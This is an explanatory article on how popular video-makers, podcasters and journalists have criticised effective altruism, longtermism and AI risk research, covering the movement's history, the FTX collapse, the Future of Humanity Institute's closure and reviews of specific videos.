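# Science communicators' criticism of effective altruism and AI risk research, and how it spreads

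## What effective altruism, longtermism and AI risk research are

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. Its members began with poverty and disease, and some later turned to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most of these members now worry chiefly about advanced AI. Since 2021, popular video-makers, podcasters and journalists have told large audiences that the movement is misguided. Many add that research on extinction risk from AI is speculative, a distraction from the damage AI already does, or paid for by people with a stake in it. Critics target effective altruism itself, the philosophy called longtermism, AI risk research, and the companies that build AI. These four share some people and money, and critics often treat them as one.

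### From distant poverty to charity evaluation

The philosopher Peter Singer wrote the essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in November 1971, when war and a cyclone had made at least nine million people in East Bengal destitute. He gives the example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and ought to wade in, even if it means getting muddy clothes. The example illustrates his principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Singer also offered a weaker version, which requires us to help only if we sacrifice nothing morally significant, and thought that even this would radically change ordinary life. Under both versions, it makes no difference how far away the victim is, or how many other people could help but do not. Giving to famine relief is therefore a duty on Singer's argument, though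 most people see it as generosity.

Singer's essay left open which relief to pay for. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, found little good data on what charities achieved, and in 2007 they set up GiveWell to evaluate charities full time. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated that about £24 would cure one person of blindness, and that a professor who kept living like a student could pay for about 42,000 cures over a lifetime. In 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Its members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, the essay inspired the founders, and 11,189 people have taken the pledge.

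The movement got its name in December 2011, when seventeen people voted on what to call the charity that would house Giving What We Can and a careers service, 80,000 Hours. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a project of working out how to do the most good with given resources, provisionally counting everyone's wellbeing equally, and then acting on the answer. Unlike Singer's principle, this definition doesn't oblige anyone to give. In a 2015 survey, 80 per cent of the movement's leaders wanted a definition without that obligation. Ordinary members leaned closer to Singer. In a 2017 survey, 56.5 per cent of respondents thought of effective altruism as a duty and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity. MacAskill says he built the definition partly so that people with many different moral views could accept it, so it reveals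 little about how the movement behaves. A critic who equates effective altruism with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, misstates the definition but may be describing many members accurately.

One early piece of advice that later became notorious was earning to give, which means taking a higher-paying job than you otherwise would and donating much of the extra. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* argues that a person better suited to a high-paying job than to, say, fighting poverty directly may contribute more by funding those who do the work. Leading organisations played the idea down from about 2015. According to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site, billionaire donors had arrived by then, and skilled people seemed scarcer than money.

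### The turn to existential risk

The concern with extinction has a separate origin. *Existential Risks*, by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined the term as covering outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential, so a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count. Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, recounts that its staff at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement and moved towards AI in the early 2010s. One chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on catastrophes grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller which warned that creating a machine far more intelligent than people would probably be humanity's last act, for good or ill. Ord also worked at the institute,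 and the movement and the study of extinction grew together partly through such shared staff.

In the effective altruism movement's first survey, in 2014, 71 per cent of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54 per cent already supported work on at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. By 2019, 22 per cent said they had switched to the long-term future or existential risk since joining. According to the EA Forum article, these causes received 34.3 per cent of the movement's funding in 2022, so about two-thirds went elsewhere even in the year when longtermism got its widest publicity. All these figures come from the movement itself, and the surveys cover only people who chose to answer.

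Longtermism is a moral view that many in the movement came to hold. MacAskill coined the word in 2017. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) gives the usual definition, that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism replaces "a" with "the". Thornley's *Summary*, which summarizes the paper where Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong view, explains it as the claim that nothing about what we do now matters more than its effect on the far future. The argument depends on how many people may live in the future. MacAskill's popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends only the weaker view.

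### Four things that critics merge

AI risk research is the study of how advanced AI could cause catastrophe and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. People also call the field AI safety. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* points out that this phrase used to refer to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

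In a clear example of the merger, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2023) wrote that the idea of AI wiping out humanity had caught on "thanks in part to Silicon Valley's fixation" on longtermism. This is partly true as history, since Bostrom and his colleagues did much of the early work. But it leaves out the simplest reason to fear AI, which is that it might kill people alive today, including the reader.

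The blogger Scott Alexander, who is close to the movement, had made this point to its members a year earlier. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander (2022) cited Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Alexander wrote that, on those dates, unaligned AI might kill anybody now under about fifty, along with everyone they know, and that people can object to this without a theory about the distant future.

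Alexander also described a hypothetical case in which longtermism would change the decision. It compares options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In it, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or buy a one per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and a donor who counts only the living has no reason to prefer one. A longtermist also counts the generations who would never be born if the war happened, and so chooses the chance of preventing it. Alexander thought such choices hardly ever come up.

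MacAskill, replying under the post, was less sure that the two outlooks would continue to agree. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would have no reason to stay. And someone who cares only about people now alive might judge the danger small compared with what aligned AI could do for them, and want to go faster. So concern for the living can support AI risk research, but only if the estimated risk is fairly high. MacAskill also conceded that critics have some excuse for treating strong longtermism and the weaker kind as the same, since in MacAskill's view the two mostly recommend the same actions at present.

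Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach Alexander's conclusion through an argument about public policy. They contend that longtermism is an unsuitable basis for policy in a democracy, because it would have governments reduce existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. Standard cost-benefit analysis, they argue, already justifies spending more on preventing catastrophe. These writers all belong to the movement or work close to it, and they have a motive to detach AI risk from an unpopular philosophy. Better evidence that concern about AI risk doesn't depend on longtermism is that people with a different background have come to share it. *Can Humanity Survive AI* describes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, as the two most prominent AI researchers to join those who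 warn of extinction.

People also combine these views in other ways. A donor who buys malaria nets on GiveWell's advice may have no view on AI or the far future. A longtermist may expect more from slow changes in people's values than from any work on AI. Some people who build AI reject all three. Yann LeCun, while in charge of AI research at Meta, answered Bengio in a debate on extinction with "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." The investor Marc Andreessen promotes "effective accelerationism". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) explains that the name is a play on effective altruism and that its supporters want AI developed faster and without limits.

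The boundary between AI risk research and the AI companies is the hardest to draw. Jan Leike, after a period at the Future of Humanity Institute, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Every major chatbot now depends on this method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has probably done more than anyone to spread the warning that AI could cause human extinction, also helped to launch Google DeepMind. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* opens with this irony. Company staff also issue warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an employee who had been at Anthropic for four months warned that AI could end humanity, and that the warning drew 142 million views on X. It is understandable for a viewer who meets the warning in that form to link it with the company.

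### The main organisations

Six bodies come up again and again in the criticism.

- Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, makes grants mainly with the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership with GiveWell and, as GiveWell (2017) records, became independent in June 2017. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports over $4 billion in grants with the couple's foundation, for causes that include malaria, farm animals and, since 2015, AI safety.
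- The Future of Humanity Institute was Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, which closed in April 2024.
- The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. It also formally endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of the movement.
- The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, issued the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it.
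- ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, lobbies politicians and the public for binding limits on superintelligent AI.
- Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was the creation of former OpenAI staff in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor to AI risk research, led its first funding round, in which Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second.

### The year 2022

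Bankman-Fried had been the movement's best example of earning to give. When Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill explained the idea to him, and he went into finance and then cryptocurrency, where he founded the exchange FTX. In March 2022, Wikipedia's *Earning to give* listed him as a prominent example and said he was the richest person in the world under thirty and meant to donate the vast majority of his profits. His FTX Foundation became a large funder of the movement's projects.

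MacAskill's book came out that August. The philosopher Steele (2022), in *Longtermism*, recalls "a barrage of media coverage" and endorsements from people such as Elon Musk, who called the book a close match for his own philosophy. The *New Yorker* ran a long profile of MacAskill, which the EA Forum article describes as positive and MacAskill describes as mixed. Around the launch, MacAskill listed complaints he was already seeing, mainly on Twitter: Musk's endorsement, the movement's ties to billionaires, the standard objections to utilitarianism, and a dislike of AI risk, seen as a "tech bro issue" or "doomsday cultism".

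In November FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange could not pay them because it had passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. It filed for bankruptcy within days. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. General reporters now covered the movement as part of a crime story, and in February 2023 *Time* published an investigation of alleged sexual harassment and abuse within the community. The fraud is relevant to assessing the judgement of leaders who had taken Bankman-Fried's money and held him up as a model, and to what a habit of maximising may lead a person to excuse, but not to whether malaria nets save lives or AI is dangerous.

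### How AI ethics and AI risk research became rivals

AI ethics centres on harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of labour. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formation of both AI ethics and AI risk research to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. Ethics researchers met at their own new conferences, organised their work around principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and put the experience of affected communities first. Risk researchers started from alignment and system safety.

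Published research on AI ethics and AI safety has a good deal in common. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares 3,555 papers from the two fields. Ethics researchers write about injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Both worry about opaque systems, irreproducible results, and weak governance.

Several events between 2020 and 2023 fed the dispute. Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's ethical AI team, lost that post in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Many in AI ethics saw this as an example of how a company treats researchers who study the harms of its products, at a time when donors were paying others to study machines that did not yet exist. Weeks after FTX collapsed, Gebru attacked effective altruism in *Wired* for promoting a dangerous brand of AI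 safety. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter cited the disputed paper in support of a pause. Gebru and the paper's other listed authors replied within days that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power already under way. The extinction statement, published two months later, did not mention present harms.

Commentators' vocabulary soon reflected the division. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier describes one group as concerned with far-future risks "that sound like science fiction" and another as "genuinely alarmed" by what chatbots and deepfakes are doing now, wording that favors the second group.

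Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also mostly work apart. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay inside one camp. The figure by itself is weak evidence of hostility, because chance alone would produce about half if the camps were equal in size, and specialists in any subject tend to work with each other. But it does mean that few people are in a position to correct one camp's picture of the other. *Studying People to Study AI* summarises work by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguish four ways in which the camps deal with each other: "radical confrontation", disengagement, separate coexistence and "critical bridging". They argue for the last.

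By the autumn of 2026, the dispute could no longer be described in terms of two camps. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions written for the American broadcaster NPR, included portraits of Gebru, Hinton and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei alongside those of the populist strategist Steve Bannon and the White House AI adviser David Sacks.

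## What popular video-makers have said about effective altruism

In August 2022, the month MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out, Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel that explains science through animation, cited the book in a video. Readers of *The possibility of civilization collapsing and longtermism* (2022), a blog post published that month, debated longtermism calmly. One found it odd that longtermists apply no discount rate to the welfare of future people, since a discount rate would give that welfare less weight the later it comes. Later that year, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder gave a much harsher introduction to longtermism.

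### Sabine Hossenfelder on longtermism

Hossenfelder is scathing for most of her roughly sixteen-minute video. Unlike effective altruists, she says, longtermists "don't really care about famines or floods", since neither could wipe out humanity. She says they think present living conditions matter little and "a few million deaths are acceptable, so long as we don't go extinct". She jokes that people are longtermists if they have put a bag of chips away to improve their chances of having children who could help populate the galaxy in a billion years.

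Much of her material comes from older academic papers and newspaper columnists. She quotes one columnist who thinks longtermism is perfectly suited to elites in technology, finance and philosophy who want to indulge "their anti-humanistic tendencies". She also quotes Singer's remark that how bad extinction would be depends on how we value lives that have not begun and may never begin. She is uneasy that so many of the movement's ideas come from a handful of philosophers around Oxford. An effective altruist who thought the video unfair agreed with her on both points. Her tone changes in the last minute, when she says it makes sense to protect the long-term future as long as we also protect the people and the environment of the present.

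People in the movement disagreed about the remark on famines. One possible reply is that people can work on one problem and still care about others. One member, however, thought Hossenfelder had accurately described the form of longtermism popular in the movement. This member said that even those who care mainly about the present do little about famines or floods, because they think other work does more good for the money. The member wanted the movement to admit that it cares less about these disasters in the everyday sense, and to explain why that is right. Another member answered that people take "don't care" to mean a lack of sympathy as well as a low priority, and so form false beliefs about longtermists.

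I think both had a point, and that the sentence predicts how a strict longtermist would spend the next pound much better than it describes anyone's feelings. The movement's large spending on malaria does not refute the sentence, because Hossenfelder expressly distinguishes longtermists from other effective altruists.

Her line about a few million deaths is harder to defend. Longtermists say that extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe that humanity survives, but that doesn't make the lesser catastrophe acceptable. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* had already addressed a similar charge from Émile Torres, whose essays, including *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), also relied on old texts. According to this reply, Bostrom suggests that we regard both the collapse of civilisation and extinction as unimaginably bad. A strong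 longtermist might still have to let millions die if the money that would save them could instead slightly reduce the chance of extinction. If Hossenfelder had put it that way, she would have had a serious objection to the theory without accusing anyone of callousness.

Hossenfelder's joke about chips exaggerated something that is in *What We Owe the Future*, and her critics were wrong to reply that nobody in the movement wants people to go out of their way to have children. The book recommends that readers consider having children as one way of doing good, and in a section headed "Bigger Is Better", MacAskill argues that we should hope for a large future civilisation. He also calls having children "a deeply personal choice" and says we shouldn't scold people who decide against it.

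Effective altruists argued at least as much about Hossenfelder's motives. One called the video a "political hit job", arguing that a theoretical physicist is too clever to misunderstand a theory as simple as longtermism, so she must have distorted it on purpose, for politics or for clicks. This critic thought she included the kind words at the end because her audience likes long-term planning. Another thought it more likely that Hossenfelder, who earns money from her videos, had noticed longtermism in the news, read some of the coverage and repeated it. On this account, she may only have skimmed the papers to check the columnists' claims, and as an outsider she might not know that moral philosophers often discuss horrible choices without recommending them.

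Press coverage explains the video better than bad faith does. Hossenfelder reads the columnists' lines aloud, and she ends by praising longtermism's best idea, which someone trying to discredit it would have had little reason to do. Her intelligence is weak evidence of bad faith, because a clever person who makes videos on many subjects may spend very little time on each. The member who accused her also complained that she had, by her own account, chosen papers that predate the publicity over recent work. That choice has some merit, since people often write more frankly before they have a public to persuade. But viewers can't learn from the old papers which ideas longtermists have since dropped or qualified.

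It is hard to know how much of this reached ordinary viewers, though a few left a record. In *Longterm-ism*, MythOfProgress (2022) shared the video on a message board about the future on 26 December and concluded from it that longtermists let theoretical dangers, such as AI taking over, outweigh "credible threats like climate change or nuclear war". Bostrom's own circle did study nuclear war. Another participant's first response was that longtermism "should be trashed", though "even Sabine explains" that long-term values are good. This person had previously posted articles from the Future of Life Institute and found that its website gave a very different impression from the video, but was still glad to have the question of its funders raised. The video's closing minute had some effect on the second participant at least, but these are only two people, both interested enough to write about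 it.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

In late April 2024, Hossenfelder made a video about the closure of Bostrom's institute at Oxford the week before. In her description of the video, reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Institute for Extinction Risk Shuts Down*, she calls the institute one of the few places in the world that studied the risk of human extinction "and a few other controversial research areas". Brilliant, which sells online courses in science and mathematics, sponsored the video. Hossenfelder has returned to AI risk since, including in September 2026, during a dispute over payments to video-makers.

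Foulkes (2024), in *Throwing the institutional baby out with the bathwater*, accused the video-maker of "sensationalist cheap jibes" and of neglecting the institute's work on AI. Foulkes usually enjoyed the channel, which by then had more than 1.25 million subscribers. She objected to the tone and emphasis but named no factual mistake. She also thought the institute was suffering from the damage that the FTX fraud had done to effective altruism's reputation.

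FTX's collapse is unlikely to have been the original cause of the Future of Humanity Institute's closure. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy imposed a freeze on hiring and fundraising starting in 2020, two years before FTX collapsed. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The fraud at FTX may have made the faculty less willing to relent.

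Someone who saw only the headlines about the institute's closure might suppose that Oxford had examined the case for worrying about extinction and rejected it. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute* mentions the £1 million Musk donated in 2015 for research on the threat from AI. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* says the institute and Bostrom "taught the world to fear existential AI risks".

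Ough's interviews suggest a more ordinary breakdown. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and run conferences without going through the university's procedures. Staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant paid into their account. Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19, got an offer of money to extend it worldwide, but the extension never happened because the paperwork was too difficult.

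The faculty had grievances too. The institute bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the bill. Staff used Gmail where the rules required Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its staff had outgrown the faculty that housed it, and most of them weren't philosophers. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and the move was badly received.

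In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned. He wrote a letter to Bostrom that praised him as a thinker but described him as a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

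Ough's article also has a conflict of interest, because the magazine that published it, *Asterisk*, takes money from the same donor, but it includes plenty that embarrasses the institute. The faculty's side comes mostly from third parties, because the university gave Ough only the general statement it had already issued, and Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment. One academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute.

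The institute's own final report helps explain that low regard. Sandberg (2024), one of the first people Bostrom hired, calls the report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. In his account, the institute looked for important questions that academics had neglected, showed that progress was possible and then passed them on to others, an approach that "obviously did not optimize for standard academic reward". In the early years money was short, and the staff had to publish in forms that other academics would recognise. With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, they produced 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007, some of them mainly to satisfy the terms of grants. Donors later freed them from much of this pressure. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told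 Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

Sandberg also describes a broader institute than Hossenfelder's title suggests. Extinction was a central concern, but the institute also did early work on human enhancement and produced a roadmap for emulating a whole brain in a computer. A programme it hosted produced the famous estimate that 47 per cent of jobs were at risk from automation, which Sandberg says people have widely misunderstood.

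None of this shows that the institute's research was good. A philosophy faculty may tire of an institute because it is difficult to deal with, even if its ideas are sound, and may tolerate weak ideas from one that is easy to deal with. The closure is therefore weak evidence about AI risk, although the faculty's apparent lack of respect for the institute counts slightly against its philosophy.

### Philosophy Tube

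Effective altruists liked another critic, Abigail Thorn, much better. Thorn is an English video-maker who explains philosophy from the political left, with costumes and acted scenes, on her channel, Philosophy Tube. The channel had about 1.3 million subscribers in 2023, when she released "The Rich Have Their Own Ethics: Effective Altruism & the Crypto Crash". In *Some Reflections on Philosophy Tube's "The Rich Have Their Own Ethics"*, a member of the movement calls the video witty, well researched and in good faith, and singles out its account of earning to give as more accurate than most in the media.

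Thorn read MacAskill's book and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), an earlier popular book on existential risk, and preferred Ord's. She quoted Carla Zoe Cremer, who had criticised the movement from within for giving ordinary members little say in its decisions. Some viewers noticed that she also defended the movement at least twice against Torres, where she thought Torres had gone too far. She suggested that the movement's keenness for influence had made it easy for someone like Bankman-Fried to exploit, but she did not blame the FTX fraud on its philosophy.

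Thorn's main argument begins with measurement. She says effective altruism "tends to favor short-term, small-scale interventions that don't tackle the root" of problems. Her example is the YouTuber MrBeast, who paid for a thousand blind people to get their sight back. Those cures can be counted, but nobody can say beforehand how much good a change in the political system would do. People who insist on measurable results will therefore keep funding cures and leave alone the system that left those patients without treatment. Thorn thinks "business clout" fills the gap between what we can measure and what would do the most good, so well-connected people from rich countries end up deciding what counts as effective. She complains that MacAskill and Ord write a lot about progress but "almost nothing about who gets to define those concepts".

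The reviewer thought this was out of date. Among the most engaged effective altruists in 2019, only 28 to 32 per cent were clearly doing short-term work with easily measured results. But around 70 per cent of the funding still went to near-term causes, which on balance supports Thorn. A better reply is that near-term work needn't be small in scale. The reviewer's examples, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project and the RESET Alcohol Initiative, both seek changes in government policy. Another viewer objected that Thorn never discusses what would be given up to fund her alternative. Money spent on changing the system can't also treat people who are dying now of preventable diseases, so she needs to show that the change is likely enough, and large enough, to make up for those deaths. She doesn't try to show this, though she might be able to.

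The reviewer mostly agreed with her about who decides, and would have liked a chapter about it in MacAskill's book. But many longtermists work to prevent extinction, which people with very different hopes for the future can support. Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then take its time to decide what to do next. MacAskill doubts this will happen but thinks we should try to come close to it. I don't find this fully reassuring, since somebody still has to decide in the meantime which risks are worth the money.

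Thorn was less careful about abortion. She said that MacAskill's book had "almost zero discussion of reproductive rights" and that in a book on duties to the unborn she would have put a warning against criminalising abortion on page one, in enormous type. MacAskill does say in the book that governments should not ban abortion or limit access to contraception. Thorn said only that he had hardly discussed the subject, but viewers could easily conclude that he hadn't taken this position. Some readers in the movement still thought she had a point. One wrote that MacAskill's sentence on abortion appears abruptly and that nothing in his reasoning up to that point supports it.

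She also presented a version of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which someone asks for your money in return for a tiny chance of an immense benefit. In her version, the benefit is preventing the birth of a "Super Hitler" who would doom the future. If the chance is one in a trillion and more than a trillion future lives are at stake, paying saves more than one life in expectation, so a person who always maximises expected value should hand over the money. The reviewer replied that the danger longtermists worry about is far more likely than that. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six.

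As another member pointed out, that reply can miss the objection. For a strong longtermist, the very small probability is that of humanity filling the galaxy with enormous numbers of people. If extinction is likely, such a future is even less likely, so the estimate of one in six makes the problem worse. The reviewer accepted this for longtermist philosophy but argued that most practical work on existential risk doesn't depend on such a future, since a population of ten billion would add up to a trillion lives in 800 years. The correct figure, at 80 years a life, is 8,000 years, which is still short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

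Thorn finishes without a verdict, saying she would never tell viewers "to either join or not join" the movement. One viewer thought the title was needlessly provocative, given that most effective altruists aren't rich. The same viewer was sorry that a critic with Thorn's philosophical skill had spent so much time on longtermism and FTX and almost none on farm animals. Several people also disliked her quoting Anthony Kalulu, a Ugandan farmer, who said there is "no chance" a person in abject poverty would name one of the movement's charities as having helped them more than the traditional agencies. The agencies are much bigger, so most poor people would name them even if the smaller charities did far more good with each pound.

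### A podcast, a TikTok and StarTalk

The American comedian Adam Conover interviewed Amy Schiller, who had just published a book about philanthropy. An effective altruist who disliked the interview alleged that, fifteen minutes in, Conover says that GiveWell recommends funding work on AI alignment, and that he had turned against GiveWell because it did not also recommend work on climate change. If he said this, he was mistaken. GiveWell recommends charities that help poor people, mostly by improving their health. The mistake is understandable, because Open Philanthropy, which does fund AI safety, grew out of a partnership with GiveWell. But it matters, since a listener who believed him might stop giving to malaria charities over a disagreement about AI.

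According to the same viewer, Conover had given to the Against Malaria Foundation but ended up thinking the Metropolitan Museum of Art or a community garden would have been a better choice. Schiller's examples of good giving included a billion-dollar strike fund for Amazon workers. The viewer attributed these choices to scope neglect, the habit of ignoring how many people a gift helps. That explanation makes sense if the purpose of giving is to save as many lives as possible, but Schiller and Conover seem to have been questioning that purpose.

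The three-minute TikTok video has nearly a million views, by TikTok's count, and more than 100,000 likes. Its maker begins with Singer's drowning child thought experiment, which even some defenders of the movement thought she explained very well, and mentions *Strangers Drowning*, a book about people who make extreme sacrifices for others. She then says that effective altruism has "an enormously well funded branch" that spends millions on conferences about AI safety, and that we should be suspicious when people decide that the most important work is what they "would have the most fun doing anyway".

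An effective altruist who shared the video first rejected some of this, then edited the post after others defended the video-maker. One person replied that the movement's conference in the San Francisco Bay Area was probably more than half about AI safety and did cost millions. Another commenter criticised the video before watching it, then watched it and declared it entirely correct. Her suspicion of motives is reasonable up to a point, because people have an incentive to believe that their duty is to take an interesting, well-paid job among clever friends. But people can enjoy work that also needs doing, and one defender of the movement argued that the fun may explain why so many people want these jobs but not why donors pay for them. The poster objected more convincingly that she describes a decline from people who gave up a great deal for the poor to people who enjoy themselves, and never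 mentions what the giving achieved or that it continues.

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in cosmology, went on StarTalk, the programme hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, to discuss his book *More Everything Forever*. The book attacks Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligent AI and for settling space. According to StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, he researched the book by reading what technology executives and their defenders had written, and consulted specialists on subjects outside his own training. He also asked the executives for interviews, telling them the book would be critical, and almost all of them refused.

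Most of what Becker says on the programme is about Musk, Sam Altman and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil predicts a "singularity" around 2045, when machines will improve so fast that they gain almost unlimited powers and can make people immortal. Becker calls this a science fiction story. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that a computer can increase, and that exponential trends always end. Chips kept improving because companies spent more and more money on them, and he thinks that trend is already over. He considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to do anything a person can, "an incoherent idea".

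Tyson challenges some of this. When Becker says it is crazy to expect such a machine to solve global warming, Tyson asks why, if the machine is smarter than the people who have failed to solve it. Becker answers that we already know the solution but lack the will. Tyson also points out that chips have become far more efficient, so energy may limit computing less than Becker thinks. When Becker explains what the executives believe, Tyson reminds him that they wouldn't talk to him. Becker replies that he can infer their beliefs from their writing, and concedes that some are sincere.

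A listener could still be confused about who believes what. Becker mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, as a group inspired by ideas of the singularity, and everyone laughs when he says it gives its staff no retirement plan because it thinks the end is near. A listener could easily miss that Yudkowsky dreads the machine that Kurzweil is looking forward to. Later Tyson's co-host, the comedian Chuck Nice, mocks the billionaires for imagining that they could build a godlike being and then control it. That is very nearly the warning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though on StarTalk it is a joke about the arrogance of the rich. Becker's remarks about the billionaires' characters don't answer Bostrom, but his claim that no such machine is coming would if it were true, and it belongs with the scientific objections that the programmer Carl Brown makes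 in his videos.

### Careful and careless portrayals

Musk comes up in nearly all of this criticism. Hossenfelder's viewers remembered him, Thorn told hers that he had recommended MacAskill's book, and Becker remarked that Musk claims to care about humanity but doesn't seem to care much about humans. One of Thorn's critics thought it unfair to bring him up because he is barely part of effective altruism. Musk did give Bostrom's institute £1 million and endorse the book, but Moskovitz and Tuna have paid for far more of the movement's work. They make less entertaining subjects, but a viewer who wants to know how money has influenced effective altruism would learn more from a video about them.

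The emphasis on Oxford is easier to justify. A few philosophers there did come up with many of the movement's ideas, and several of its own members share the critics' discomfort about that. Video-makers can also fairly quote the shocking conclusions that philosophers have published. But viewers need to know whether the writer was recommending something or testing a theory, and whether anyone acts on it, so that they can tell a belief that guides the movement from something one member once wrote in a paper.

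Thorn took more care than Hossenfelder. She compared two recent books, told her audience where another critic had been unfair, and mostly criticised things her targets had said or done. Hossenfelder relied on columnists who already disliked her subject, and presented a claim about priorities as one about what people find acceptable. Having more time doesn't seem to help video-makers make many fewer mistakes. The TikTok got most of its facts right in three minutes, while Conover had an hour and, if the complaint is accurate, confused a charity evaluator with a funder of AI research.

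Some of the replies were no more careful. The person who made the strongest point about Pascal's mugging later admitted they hadn't seen Thorn's video. The member who called Hossenfelder's video a hit job faulted her for ignoring recent writing on longtermism, but the example they gave was *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's 2015 book about charity. The same member had emailed other critics, never got an answer, and concluded that it was hard to start a conversation with someone who had already disparaged you in public.

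## The moral objections to longtermism

Much of what Hossenfelder and Thorn told their viewers was already in print. The best-known written attacks on longtermism are by the philosopher Émile Torres. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres recalls being a "true believer" who published dozens of articles defending longtermism and spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute, but who had begun to doubt it by the end of 2019. Torres published two long essays against it in 2021, in *Current Affairs* in July and in *Aeon* in October.

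Torres objects to what longtermists conclude from adding up lives, not to caring about the future. In Current Affairs, Torres argues that distance in time should make no more difference to what we owe people than distance in space, which extends Singer's point about East Bengal.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. Then 10¹⁶ people, or ten million billion, have yet to live. Bostrom asks what it would be worth to cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the cut is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. Its expected value is

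10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

a hundred times a million lives. On this reckoning, an action that will almost certainly make no difference is better than one that is sure to save a million people.

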